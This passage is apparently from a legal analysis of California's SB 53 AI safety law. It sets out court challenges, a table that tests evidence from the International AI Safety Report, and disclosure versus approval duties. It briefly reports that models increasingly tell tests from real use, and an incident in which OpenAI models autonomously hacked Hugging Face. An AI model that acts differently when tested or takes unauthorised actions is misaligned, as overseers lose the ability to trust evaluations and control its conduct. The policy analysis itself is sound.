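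Companies have so far mostly challenged other kinds of AI law in court. Besides its cases in California and Colorado, xAI sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people. The judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after its passage to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that he also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. xAI has appealed. A company that sued over SB 53 now, more than a year after Newsom signed it, could expect the same objection about delay if it sought an immediate injunction, though it could still win the case.

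In November 2026, online safety and consumer groups also sued five leading AI developers to stop them from developing more advanced models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If that case gets far enough, a judge may have to weigh evidence of catastrophic risk without a legislature's judgment to defer to. In the 2011 case about power plants, Justice Ginsburg thought courts were poorly equipped for that kind of task.

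By early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether a record like SB 53's can support an AI safety law under the First Amendment, and nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 itself. The closest case is xAI's appeal over California's training-data law, but the state defends that law as a way to inform consumers and does not need to show any risk of catastrophe.

### A worked example (author's analysis)

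The table applies the constitutional tests to three statements from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The assessments are the author's own and do not come from any ruling. "Disclosure" means publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents, as SB 53 requires. "Approval" means getting the state's permission before releasing a model, which SB 53 does not require and SB 1047 would not have required.

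| Statement | Duty | Rational-basis review | Intermediate scrutiny | What an opponent would quote | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers already use AI in cyberattacks | Disclosure | More than enough | Proves a real harm, but not that disclosure reduces it | The writers could not say whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe overall | Attacks without human oversight; proof that incident reports improve defences |
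| Attackers already use AI in cyberattacks | Approval | More than enough | Proves a real harm, but not that approval would prevent it | Defenders can use AI to find the same flaws, so delay may hurt them | Whether attackers gain more than defenders; why milder rules fail |
| Developers could not rule out help with biological weapons | Disclosure | More than enough | Supports a reasonable prediction and shows that companies hold the key evidence | Some experts think novices would still struggle with equipment, materials and procedures | Gaps in what companies now disclose |
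| Developers could not rule out help with biological weapons | Approval | More than enough | Shows a possible grave harm, but gives no likelihood | Companies added safeguards without being forced to | How much models help novices; failures of voluntary safeguards; a workable test for approval |
| Expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly" | Disclosure | Enough | Proves a dispute; may support an interest in learning more | Some experts find it implausible, and current systems cannot cause it | Deceptive behaviour outside tests; forecasts with numbers |
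| Expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly" | Approval | Probably enough | Almost certainly too little by itself | The same, plus the warning that including a risk does not mean it "requires policy action" | A supported estimate of likelihood; reliable tests; proof that milder rules fail |

Under rational-basis review, a legislature could pass all six combinations in the table without any scientific assessment. The International AI Safety Report would matter only if a court decided that the duty burdens speech.

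Intermediate scrutiny is also an assumption, and a court might instead apply strict scrutiny to SB 53's published risk summaries, as the Ninth Circuit did to California's climate-risk reports in November 2026. Incident reports should be easier to defend because they describe events that have already happened, go to the state and are exempt from public-records requests. If a court struck down the summaries, the rest of SB 53 could survive because legislators made its provisions severable.

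The argument for disclosure is probably stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, although cyberattacks provide the best evidence of harm. A developer that adds safeguards because its tests were inconclusive has shown that outsiders need the results to judge the risk. The TikTok decision also supports this argument, since the justices accepted a reasonable prediction of what China "might" do.

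Requiring state approval before a model's release is much harder to justify than requiring disclosure. If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring permission first would be a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Even if a court did not treat it as one, the state would have to explain why disclosure was not enough and what a model must do to pass. The finding that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use is a good reason to worry about loss of control, but it also suggests that a state reviewer could approve a dangerous model by mistake.

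A legislator who tried to fill the gap by multiplying a small probability of loss of control by an enormous number of deaths would have to choose the probability, because the International AI Safety Report gives no percentage. The company's lawyers would ask where the number came from. A survey of experts' estimates, with the reasons for the high and low ones, would help.

New incidents could help California defend SB 53 more than new surveys could. In July 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. They cited a recent incident in which OpenAI models had inadvertently and autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. SB 53 covers attacks carried out without human direction, but an incident must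 cause or threaten far greater damage than this one to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Under *Turner*, California could use evidence of the incident even though it happened after the law passed.

SB 53 should produce more evidence of this kind. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The Department of Technology must review recent evidence every year and advise legislators on whether the law still covers the right models and developers. If legislators later want a stricter law, they could rely on several years of incident reports, but if those reports show very few serious incidents, a company challenging the stricter law would cite them instead.
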